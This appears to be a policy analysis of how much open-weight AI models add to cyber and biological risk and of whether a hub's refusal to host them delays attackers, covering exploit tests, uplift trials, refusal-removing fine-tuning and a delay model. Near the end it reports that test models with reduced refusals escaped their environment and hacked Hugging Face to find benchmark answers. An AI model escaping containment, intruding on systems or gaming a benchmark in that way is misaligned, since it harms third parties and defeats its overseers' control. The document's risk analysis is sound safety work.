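In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, tested GLM-5.3 on current software, the Firefox browser, which hundreds of millions of people use. When Mozilla, Firefox's maker, fixes a security flaw, the fix is often visible in the browser's public code before users receive the update. The researchers asked whether the model could use that interval, known as the patch gap.

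GLM-5.3 had up to 48 hours to produce a working attack on each Firefox version in an offline copy of the environment, using only the information that was public when that version came out. An attack counted if visiting a web page was enough to let the attacker read a file on a simulated user's computer. GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

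Memorization is a much less plausible explanation here than in Irregular's test. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, before the Firefox versions came out, so the model is unlikely to have seen the fixes in training. The test also used real software, so there is no concern that the testers planted a convenient route.

Other details limit what we can conclude from the experiment. The attacks on the most recent versions all relied on one additional flaw, so the six successes are less independent than they seem. Ament and colleagues reported that flaw, and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October. The researchers also spent around $100,000 on similar attempts on Chrome, which failed. They thought better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might do better, and mentioned Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were due in November.

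The $1,000 figure also leaves out preparation. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and building the offline environment, so six attacks at $1,000 each made up at most about 6% of the total. Some of the rest paid for research that a criminal would not need to do, and a criminal group could reuse any preparation it did need. Still, the researchers were skilled people imitating an unsophisticated hacker. The experiment shows that GLM-5.3 can do work that used to require an expert or special access to a closed model, but not that a novice could get it to do that work.

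Ament and colleagues paid other companies to run the model, and neither those companies nor Z.ai blocked the work. The researchers had described it as a security exercise, but say it otherwise looked just like a real attack. They make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders, who can use the same models to find and fix flaws.

### Why the lag estimates differ

Two weeks before the Firefox experiment appeared, Barry reported in Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. That lag is at the upper end of AISI's range of four to seven months and much longer than the lag in general ability, which Epoch AI estimated at an average of four months in the first part of 2026.

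Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists other estimates of the lag, including one of about seven months for reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Another method ranks hacking tasks by how long they take human professionals, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. 4o4-ai, summarising Jack Clark's newsletter *Import AI*, reports a study that used this method and put Z.ai's earlier model GLM-5 5.7 months behind.

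| Source | What the lag is based on | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Internal cyber tests | 6 to 10 |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 |
| 4o4-ai, on GLM-5 | Length of hacking task | 5.7 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026, on GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow cyber tasks | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026, on GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Just under 7 |
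| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 |
| Barry, October 2026, on GLM-5.3 | Index of cyber benchmarks | 6 to 7 |

Much of the spread comes from the choice of task. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and almost seven on long ones. Open-weight models can also be less far behind in cyber than in general ability. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February 2026 in cyber ability and one from December 2025 in general ability, the opposite of Epoch AI's pattern. According to jc-aiwiki, a wiki with summaries of AI research, Epoch AI's cyber index combines about 15 benchmarks, most of which test building exploits. An attacker also needs to find flaws, which few benchmarks measure cleanly.

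Another part of the spread probably arises because closed models improve unevenly. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out in early February 2026. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. An open-weight model from August that is better than the February models and slightly worse than the April ones would be more than six months behind if dated by the last closed model it equalled, but only four to five months behind if dated by the one it nearly equals. This may be why Barry's estimate sounds less worrying than Anthropic's comparison with Mythos Preview, although both could be right about the same model.

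A lag in months also doesn't show how large the difference in ability is. Suppose closed models gain two points a month on some test, so an open-weight model six months behind trails by 12 points. If closed models speed up to six points a month and the lag stays the same, the difference grows to 36 points, but the open-weight model is also improving three times as fast as before. A hub that looked only at the lag would notice no change while the models it distributed became much more dangerous.

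In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Today, and no model could complete "Cooling Tower", AISI's simulation of an attack on industrial control systems. By July, the best closed models were completing "The Last Ones" in six or seven of ten attempts. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months, according to jc-aiwiki. At the central estimate, an open-weight developer who was six months behind and kept to the old pace would have needed about 13 months to catch up with Mythos Preview. If Anthropic's comparison is right, Z.ai came close to it in less than five months.

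AISI sensibly treats the lag as preparation time, during which defenders can use the strongest closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar models without safeguards. To judge marginal risk, however, it is more useful to compare a new open-weight model with those attackers already have. GLM-5.3 was a big step up from GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

### From ability to attacks

None of these tests measured uplift directly, which would require comparing people who had an open-weight model with similar people who had only their usual tools. The tests support only a rough guess about who gains. A state agency with its own exploit developers probably gains little beyond speed. A novice could in theory gain a lot, but would still have to choose targets, get initial access and turn a break-in into money.

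The largest gains may go to criminal groups in between. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds back organised cybercrime. Its members already buy access to victims' networks from brokers and trade tools in underground markets. In his view, a privately run model could help with many stages at once, with a few people managing teams of AI agents. This is a forecast based on how such groups work, made before there was much evidence of what they were doing with GLM-5.2. If he is right, a model that fails at the hardest exploits could still matter.

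Some evidence now comes from real attacks. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). The attackers had combined automated tools with either cheap open-weight models or illicitly resold access to other models. The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

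Hugging Face's own 2024 test counted an attack as worse even if a model only lowered its cost, so the word "novel" is weak support for neutral hosting. An attacker who can try many more targets does more damage, even if they only get into the poorly protected ones. The agency's report is therefore better evidence of added harm than any of the benchmark scores, and it suggests that the harm so far falls mostly on organisations with poor security.

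The rise began in September, just after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, but the timing doesn't show how much of it comes from open weights. Some of the attackers were using resold access, which they would have had without any open-weight model, and attackers who lost their open-weight models might have bought more of it. Investigators may also have become better at recognising AI-assisted attacks. Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports the FBI's warning of 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. The warning makes the threat look more serious, but "AI-enabled" covers closed models as well, so it should raise an estimate of what open weights add by less than the UK report does.

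## How much do open-weight models now add to the risk of biological weapons?

Unlike cyberattacks, biological attacks are so rare that almost everything we know about how much AI adds to the risk comes from tests, few of which involve a laboratory. The most rigorous tests also used closed models, so any estimate for open-weight models is partly inference.

### A chain of steps

A biological attack requires someone to find information, turn it into a plan, do the laboratory work and use the result. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) models attacks with several stages by multiplying the probabilities of success at each stage, assuming the earlier stages succeeded.

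A model can help with one step of a biological attack without adding much to the overall risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a novice has a 90% chance of finding the information, a 20% chance of turning it into a workable plan, a 5% chance of carrying out that plan in a laboratory and a 50% chance of using the result as intended. The chance of completing all four steps is 0.45%. A model that raises the first figure to 99% raises the total only to about 0.5%, because the novice was already likely to find the information.

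A model that doubles the chance of a workable plan could double the total from 0.45% to 0.9% if the people it helps succeed in the laboratory as often as those who can plan without help. The 5% figure for laboratory work described only people who could already plan without help. People who need a model to plan may be worse in the laboratory, and if none of them can do the work, the total stays at 0.45%.

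Expected harm also depends on how many people try. A model could therefore raise the risk without improving anyone's chance of success, if it led more people to think an attempt was worthwhile.

### Knowledge tests and expert opinion

The easiest evidence to gather comes from giving models exam questions. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3, a closed model, outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Open-weight models now beat experts on such questions too. The US company Reflection AI released its first open-weight model, Beam, in November 2026 and compared it with 12 other open models, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results on four tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. The expert scores below are approximate.

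| Test | Experts | Kimi K3 | Beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 33% | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| Advanced biology problems | 14% | 47.9% | 37.9% |
| Virology, text questions only | 21.1% | 50.5% | 52% |
| Work with human pathogens | 31% | 60% | 61% |

GLM-5.2 did best on the virology questions, with 56.4%. The closed model Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on a version that includes images, according to Anthropic's system card (2026). The two scores aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the best open-weight models have nearly caught up on this kind of question.

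High scores show that the model contains the knowledge, but not that a beginner would know what to ask or notice a wrong answer.

Expert review can test more than an exam can, because the reviewers work through a whole plan with the model. Anthropic had specialists do this with a version of Mythos 5.1 whose safeguards it had removed. The biologists rated the model's help at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. But they also found quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten and figures that were guesses. The model tended to tell users that practical obstacles were not a problem until someone challenged it. Users who knew enough to challenge it caught more of the errors, while others carried them into their plans.

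Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as able to give significant help with known weapons to people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. It calls this a conservative assumption because it can't tell with confidence whether the model is that capable. Expert opinion can't settle the question because, without a comparison group, nobody knows how well the same people would have done with a search engine.

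### Trials with a comparison group

A controlled trial fills that gap by giving some people a model and others only the internet. These trials were still unusual in 2025. That July, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven leading AI companies, Anthropic, with running one for biological weapons. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a weapon.

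Anthropic later ran a harder trial with PhD-level experts, who had to write a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a challenging virus. The consulting firm Deloitte designed the task and the scoring rubric. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reports that experts with that model scored 1.97 times as high as experts with only the internet. The ratio was 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.32 for the older Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic had registered in advance that a ratio above 2 would be an important warning sign.

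The result was just below that threshold. The group using Opus 4.5 averaged 0.668, which implies that its control group averaged about 0.339. If the control group had averaged just under 0.334, the uplift would have exceeded 2. Anthropic gives no group sizes, but a difference that small could easily be chance. Participants also had four days in the Opus 4.5 trial and two in the Opus 4 trial, so Anthropic compared each model with its own control group, but the ratios may still not be fully comparable.

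The trial's other measure was the number of critical failures in a protocol, out of a possible 18. Anthropic says even one would probably make a protocol unworkable. Although Opus 4.5 almost doubled the score, protocols written with it still averaged 5.8 critical failures, and the warning line was 4.5.

Novices can gain more than experts from AI models, at least on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments difficult questions and design problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also outscored experts working without it on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

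The models often did better alone than when novices used them. Safeguards made little difference, as 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be misused. Most of the models in the study were closed, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Results on a computer would matter less if novices failed in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of whether they do. The nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks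 used a harmless stand-in, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). With so few completions, the difference is almost no evidence of which group was better.

Hong and colleagues planned the trial around completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but far fewer people succeeded. At the rates they saw, they estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so a null result is weak evidence that AI makes no difference.

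They also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, chosen after seeing the results, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have modestly reduced the chance of success, had no effect, or more than doubled it. But that range is hard to reconcile with the fourfold gain on computer tasks, so the sceptics are right that test scores overstate how much AI helps in a laboratory.

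The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, and finished one task, growing cells, about six days sooner. This resembles the invented example above, in which a model gets more people through the early steps but few of them can finish. The models also gave wrong answers when participants needed precise genetic sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because manual technique is easier to learn by watching someone.

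Forecasters had expected novices to do better, and AI to help them more, than the results showed. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed biosecurity experts, virologists and people with strong forecasting records before the results were out (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). According to Hong and colleagues, the respondents predicted that 12% of novices would succeed without AI and 27% with it.

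This trial offers only limited reassurance, because its conditions could overstate or understate the risk. Participants received a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and they never had to combine the tasks into one project. But they also worked alone, with models from mid-2025. *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, a GovAI post by a co-author, says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real-world effects, and recommends running one every six months. No laboratory trial of similar size seems to have tested a 2026 model.

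The same post advises AI companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them. Developing them early matters most for open-weight models, because people could download a model before a trial produces an alarming result.

### gpt-oss and the choice of comparison

OpenAI's gpt-oss, released in August 2025, is the best-documented case of a developer deciding whether an open-weight model was too dangerous to publish. Before then, developers had mostly tested whether a model refused harmful requests, but users can remove those refusals.

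Before gpt-oss was released, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make it as dangerous as they could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Further training brought refusals close to zero without damaging the model's other abilities. They then trained it on biology problems and on using a web browser, since browsing had improved earlier models' scores.

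Fine-tuning greatly improved the model's scores on some tests. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version outscored human experts. The fine-tuned version still fell well short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss model with a version of its closed model o3 that did not refuse requests. The gpt-oss model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's internal tests and lower on the rest. On SecureBio's tests, the two scored about the same on average. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability, the level at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and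 concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach that level.

Wallace and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, open-weight models that people could already download. Gpt-oss was generally the best of them, but not by much. The researchers accepted that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but called the marginal risk minimal, and OpenAI published the weights.

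Each of these comparisons could have gone differently with another baseline. Wallace and colleagues used o3 as their closed comparison, although OpenAI was already treating a newer closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. Their finding that gpt-oss was no better than o3 was reassuring only because o3 was below the High threshold. The open-weight baseline was also very new. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis, so gpt-oss would have looked like a larger advance a few months earlier. The advance would have looked larger still against a baseline without any language models.

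Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned their own model, gpt-oss, for harm to estimate its worst case, but they did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models this way. If they had, the added risk from gpt-oss would probably have looked even smaller.

The attacker in the test was skilled, but a skilled person has to do the fine-tuning only once. If that person uploads the result to a hub as a derivative model, people who couldn't have trained it themselves can download it.

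### Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Beam

Few public biological tests exist for the strongest 2026 open-weight models. UK AISI and CAISI focused on cyber capabilities in their joint assessment of Kimi K3, and neither institute seems to have published a biological assessment of that model or GLM-5.3. Most of the available evidence comes from Reflection AI, which tested other open-weight models for comparison with Beam.

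Besides the knowledge tests, Reflection AI ran a trial with 20 people who had no science background and no education beyond undergraduate level. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, without knowing which model they had. Participants had five hours to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus that scientists had reconstructed before. A specialist scored the plans against 14 weighted criteria.

Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. The Beam group averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6, but one person with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift.

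The trial can't support that conclusion, because it had no group without AI. Kimi K3 helped at least one person in ten a great deal if novices with only a search engine would all have scored zero, but it may have helped nobody if one of them would also have scored 56. The median of zero isn't very reassuring either, since a biological attack needs only one capable person. With ten people per group, the trial can't show whether the score of 56 reflected the model, the person or luck.

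Refusals may also partly explain Beam's lower average. In a SecureBio test, Beam correctly refused 64.6% of high-risk biological requests. Only Muse Glimmer did better, while gpt-oss scored 61.3% and none of the other ten models exceeded 35.9%. Reflection AI does not describe any harmful fine-tuning of Beam like OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, so its results are weaker evidence of what a determined user could get out of the model.

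Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", which means no material change relative to comparable open-weight models. OpenAI's baseline in 2025 included Kimi K2, and by November 2026 Reflection AI was using the newer Kimi K3. Beam may well add no risk beyond Kimi K3's, but this comparison doesn't show how much risk Kimi K3 added when it came out. Meta also tested its open release Code World Model and judged it unlikely to add to the risk of catastrophe (*Code World Model Preparedness Report*, 2026). All three developers had an interest in finding that their own models were safe to release.

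### Leaving the dangerous data out

Some developers filter training data to try to keep hazardous knowledge out of their models. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out hazardous biosecurity material and roughly halved the data from several biology-related sources.

Wallace and colleagues tested whether halving some of gpt-oss's biology data had an effect by comparing the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability without the same reduction. After they removed the refusals from both, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict, so the reduction apparently achieved little. But halving some biology data is very different from removing all the hazardous material, so this isn't good evidence against stricter filtering.

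The gpt-oss work also doesn't settle whether later fine-tuning restores what filtering removes. The extra training raised the model's biology scores, but some of the gain came from the loss of refusals, and the rest could have been new learning. In principle, anyone with the weights and the missing data can resume the training. Filtering then delays them for a time that depends on how hard the data are to find and how much computing the training takes. That could still stop a novice, even if it wouldn't stop a well-funded laboratory.

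Biological design models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, raise the same question. Scientists use them to predict what a protein does or to propose new proteins. They are usually much smaller than general-purpose language models, and many are available on hubs. There is much less public evidence about their risks than about those of chatbots. Developers can leave data on dangerous viruses out of the training set, but there are few tests of how well this works after fine-tuning.

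Until recently, novices could do little with a design model because running one and interpreting its output took specialist skill. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that AI agents can now do some design work on their own, which opens these abilities to more people. Agents also let experts try far more designs than before. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) adds that software that lets a model plan and use other tools can make it more capable, and can even get around restrictions in the underlying model. A hub might therefore host a language model and a design model that each look harmless but are more useful to an attacker together than either is alone.

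### Are skill and materials still the barrier?

Sceptics reply that information was never the main obstacle. An attacker still needs practical skill, equipment and materials, which a downloaded model does not provide. The best support for this view is the laboratory trial, in which about 95% of participants failed to complete the core tasks despite having excellent models and all the materials they needed.

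A difficult laboratory stage keeps the total probability low, as the sceptics argue, but a model can still multiply that probability by improving another stage. Even a small probability matters if the harm could be a pandemic. The trial also does not rule out substantial help in the laboratory, since its range for a typical task extends to 2.6 times.

The trial is also getting old. Its participants used closed models, including o3, which scored roughly the same as the fine-tuned gpt-oss on SecureBio's tests. People have therefore been able to download a model with comparable biological knowledge since August 2025, and newer open-weight models are probably better. The trial is a reasonable guide to what open-weight models could add for novices at that time, but probably an underestimate of what they add now.

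It is harder to assess whether models help people obtain materials. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and Reflection AI tested whether models could design orders that screening software would miss. Kimi K3 did best, with an average score of 46.2%, but nobody placed an order, and other AI models did the grading. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 unreliable at a similar task and plans to retire its test because it doubts that a high-scoring design would work biologically. The evidence that models help people evade screening is therefore weak, but the scores are high enough that suppliers shouldn't assume their screening will catch these orders.

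The sceptics' argument is weakest for people who already have laboratory skills. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that experience changed the benefit of AI on the cell-growing task, but they had excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory practice. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers should specify which attacker they have in mind before testing a model. Tests on novices are weak evidence of how much a model would help a trained biologist or a state programme.

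The most worrying judgement about those more capable attackers comes from Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, a closed model, which says that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. If open-weight models trail in biology by only a few months, as they do in other fields, one of similar ability, without lasting safeguards, could be available for download in 2027. Nobody appears to have measured in a laboratory how much such a model would help a trained biologist. In its post on the Active Site trial, GovAI calls for pilot studies of expert uplift to begin now, and expects them to be substantially harder to run than the trial with novices.

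## Whom would a hub's refusal stop?

A hub that refuses to host an open-weight model prevents harm only if some attackers then go without it, so the hosting counterfactual matters as well as marginal risk. If the same files are on another site, most attackers lose only the time it takes to find them, even if the model is far more dangerous than anything before it.

### Other routes to the same model

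Someone who can't download a model from one hub has at least four alternatives:

- **The developer.** A company that wants people to have its model can put the files on its own site.
- **Another hub.** A developer can upload to several hubs on the same day.
- **File sharing.** People can pass the weights on over BitTorrent, as they did with Meta's first LLaMA model.
- **Paid access.** A hosting company may sell the use of the model.

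These routes don't suit every attacker equally well, but a determined attacker needs only one to work. A hosting company could refuse harmful requests, although the companies Epoch AI paid for its Firefox experiment did not. Hubs don't scan files from BitTorrent for malware, so the user has to trust that no stranger has altered them.

Files have usually survived removal, as copies of GPT-4chan and DeepNude did. In the largest case, Civitai banned image models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies. That July, the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

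It is much harder to say how many users followed the files to other hosts. Finding out would require counting downloads on every host before and after a removal, and nobody seems to have published such a count. Removal probably reduces casual use, because Hugging Face's downloads are concentrated in a few models, which suggests that most people take what is well known or easy to find.

These cases are also an imperfect guide to a model like GLM-5.3. Hobbyists rescued the Civitai models because they cared about them, while a large company has a commercial reason to keep its model available. An obscure derivative model might have neither devoted users nor a company behind it. If a hub deletes a fine-tuned copy that 50 people have downloaded, it may disappear, at least until someone with the skill makes another.

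### Attackers and defenders

How long a refusal delays someone depends on who they are. Zhang proposes describing an attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time horizon. Knowledge of biology or hacking affects how much harm a person could do with a model but has little effect on how quickly they could find another copy, which depends more on money, infrastructure and patience.

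States and organised criminal groups have plenty of all three. They can steal weights, buy access through an intermediary or train their own model on the outputs of a better one. If a foreign company has released a similar model, they can download it.

Opportunistic attackers would try something harmful if it were easy but won't work hard to do it. A teenager who wants to break into a school's network may give up if the first search result is a dead link. Such attackers far outnumber state hacking teams, and their number grows as the tools get easier to obtain.

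Defenders range from banks with large security teams to volunteers who maintain free software at weekends. Most obey the law, which limits how they can get a model the hub refuses to host. A hospital's security staff will not buy stolen access, and their employer may forbid downloads from BitTorrent or an unfamiliar hub. A refusal can therefore delay a small defender longer than it delays a criminal gang.

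### Commey's model

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) models this difference mathematically. A developer has a dangerous AI model and must decide whether to release the weights. While the developer withholds them, sophisticated adversaries and defenders each look for an adequate substitute, such as a stolen copy or a rival's model.

Each group finds a substitute at its own rate, written $\lambda$. Commey assumes this rate is constant, so a group that has searched for a year without success is no closer than when it started. The average wait is $1/\lambda$ years. His baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. He chose these rates for illustration and did not measure them.

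One of his results concerns a fixed date. Divide a year into $n$ short periods, in each of which the group has a chance $\lambda/n$ of finding a substitute. Its chance of finding nothing all year is $(1-\lambda/n)^n$, which approaches $e^{-\lambda}$ as the periods get shorter. Over $t$ years the chance is $e^{-\lambda t}$. If the developer releases the model instead, the group has it for certain. Release therefore raises the group's chance of having the capability by $e^{-\lambda t}$, and if the model's usefulness to the group is $q$, the expected capability that release adds is

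$$\Delta C = q\,e^{-\lambda t}.$$

Suppose $q$ is 1 for everyone. After one year, release has added $e^{-0.95}$, or about 0.39 units, for sophisticated adversaries and $e^{-0.70}$, or about 0.50 units, for defenders. The adversaries gain less because they would probably have found another route anyway. Opportunistic attackers with no other route have a rate close to zero, so release adds almost a full unit for them.

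The advantage to defenders is fragile. In Commey's own baseline, the model is slightly more useful to adversaries ($q = 1.10$) than to defenders ($q = 0.95$), which changes the two figures to 0.43 and 0.47. With those values, release adds more for adversaries than for defenders for about the first seven months, and more for defenders after that.

The other result concerns how long each group has the capability. Commey gives later years less weight, using a discount rate $\rho$ of 0.35 a year. A group that has the capability from the start gets $1/\rho$, or about 2.86 discounted years of use. A group that waits until time $T$ gets $e^{-\rho T}/\rho$. Averaging this over all the possible waits gives

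$$A = \frac{1}{\rho}\int_0^\infty \lambda e^{-\lambda t}e^{-\rho t}\,dt = \frac{\lambda}{\rho(\lambda+\rho)}.$$

If the developer withholds the model, adversaries get about 2.09 discounted years with the capability and defenders get about 1.90. $A$ always rises with $\lambda$, so withholding gives adversaries more time than defenders whenever adversaries find substitutes faster.

Neither result shows that the developer should release the model. Commey also counts misuse by opportunists, the other benefits of access and the drawback of being unable to recall the weights. Under his baseline assumptions, the best policy is to give selected defenders the model first and release it to everyone later. Immediate release with safeguards ranks a close second, followed by permanent controlled access and then release with minimal restrictions. The safeguards help even though experts can remove them,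 because they deter some opportunists.

Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate release with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them and controlled access in 18.3%. When he widened the ranges of the assumptions, the share for controlled access rose to 32.3%, almost level with safeguarded release. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose and are not probabilities. The model is more useful for showing what needs to be measured, above all how fast each group finds a substitute.

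### One hub instead of one developer

When a developer withholds a model, people can't get the weights unless they have another source. A hub usually decides whether to host a model when the developer has already released the weights or is about to, so users it refuses can look for the same files elsewhere or for a substitute.

Commey's model can be adapted to a hub's refusal. He adds the rates of a group's independent routes to a capability, so a refusal removes one rate from the sum and leaves the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people turned away by one hub find the files elsewhere after an average of one day if they are sophisticated adversaries, one week if they are defenders and 30 days if they are opportunistic attackers. Adding the rates for these routes to Commey's baseline rates gives the following chances of still lacking the capability.

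| Group | One year after a developer withholds | One week after one hub refuses | 30 days after one hub refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 39% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Defenders | 50% | 36% | 1% |
| Opportunistic attackers | Almost 100% | 79% | 37% |

A year after the hub's refusal, all three figures would be close to zero. On these assumptions, the refusal would delay opportunists by a few weeks and barely inconvenience a state. It would also delay defenders, though for less time.

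The calculation assumes that everybody keeps looking, but some people don't. If 30 of every 100 opportunists give up at the first obstacle, the refusal stops those 30 for good. It may also permanently stop defenders whose employers allow downloads from only one approved hub. The strongest argument for a single hub's refusal therefore depends on how many attackers give up that easily, and there is hardly any evidence about that.

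The model also treats the routes as independent, which they may not be. If the largest hub refuses an AI model, smaller hubs might do the same, or the developer might strengthen the safeguards to get it accepted. But publicity could also lead people to share more copies. If other hubs joined the refusal, the result would be closer to the first column of the table, but it would match that column only if the developer and the hosting companies also stopped supplying the AI model.

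### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 Hugging Face itself needed a model to defend against an attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion by a system of AI agents. The agents got in through a malicious dataset, collected passwords and other credentials, and moved through several internal clusters of machines over a weekend. The company found unauthorised access to some internal datasets but no tampering with the public models it hosts.

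Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, had alerted staff to the intrusion. They then needed to reconstruct the intruder's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading commercial models, which meant submitting large amounts of real attack code. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff instead ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on the company's own servers, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

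Hugging Face did not yet know whose models had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own. It had been testing several models, including an unreleased prototype, on a hacking benchmark, with their refusals reduced to measure their full capability. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the benchmark's solutions. Hugging Face was already containing the breach when OpenAI got in touch. OpenAI later published a technical report on the incident, and METR and Redwood Research published an analysis (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026).

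Defenders of neutral hosting have reason to cite this case. In an emergency, an honest user could not get the help it needed from closed models but got it from an open-weight model. Running that model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company's systems, which no outside service could have done. Keeping weights closed had not prevented the attack, since the attacking models were closed.

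The case supports only a narrow conclusion, however. GLM-5.2 analysed the attack, but Hugging Face does not credit it with stopping the intruder. Reading logs takes different skills from building exploits, and Commey makes the related point that one model can replace another for one security task without replacing it for the rest. A weaker model might have analysed the attack well enough. One commenter below the disclosure asked whether a much smaller open-weight model would do for companies without expensive servers. If it would, a hub could refuse the most dangerous models without much hindering people who investigate attacks.

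The breach also shows what critics are afraid of. Models with reduced refusals broke into a well-staffed technology company without anyone telling them to attack it. Once an open-weight model reaches the same level, many more people will be able to run something similar. OpenAI was at least able to shut its prototype away afterwards.

Although Hugging Face has an obvious interest in open weights, it wrote that the episode was no argument against safeguards on hosted models. It also advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. Anyone who does this has less to fear if a hub later refuses to host the model, because the hub can't delete their copy.

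### Letting the right people in

Developers of closed models could also fix the problem by recognising honest defenders. After the breach, OpenAI added Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted organisations fuller access to its models' cyber abilities. Anthropic expanded a similar programme in October. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) describes its three tiers. The lowest covers defensive work such as incident response, the middle adds authorised attacks on a client's systems, and the highest is for a few organisations that test safety systems.

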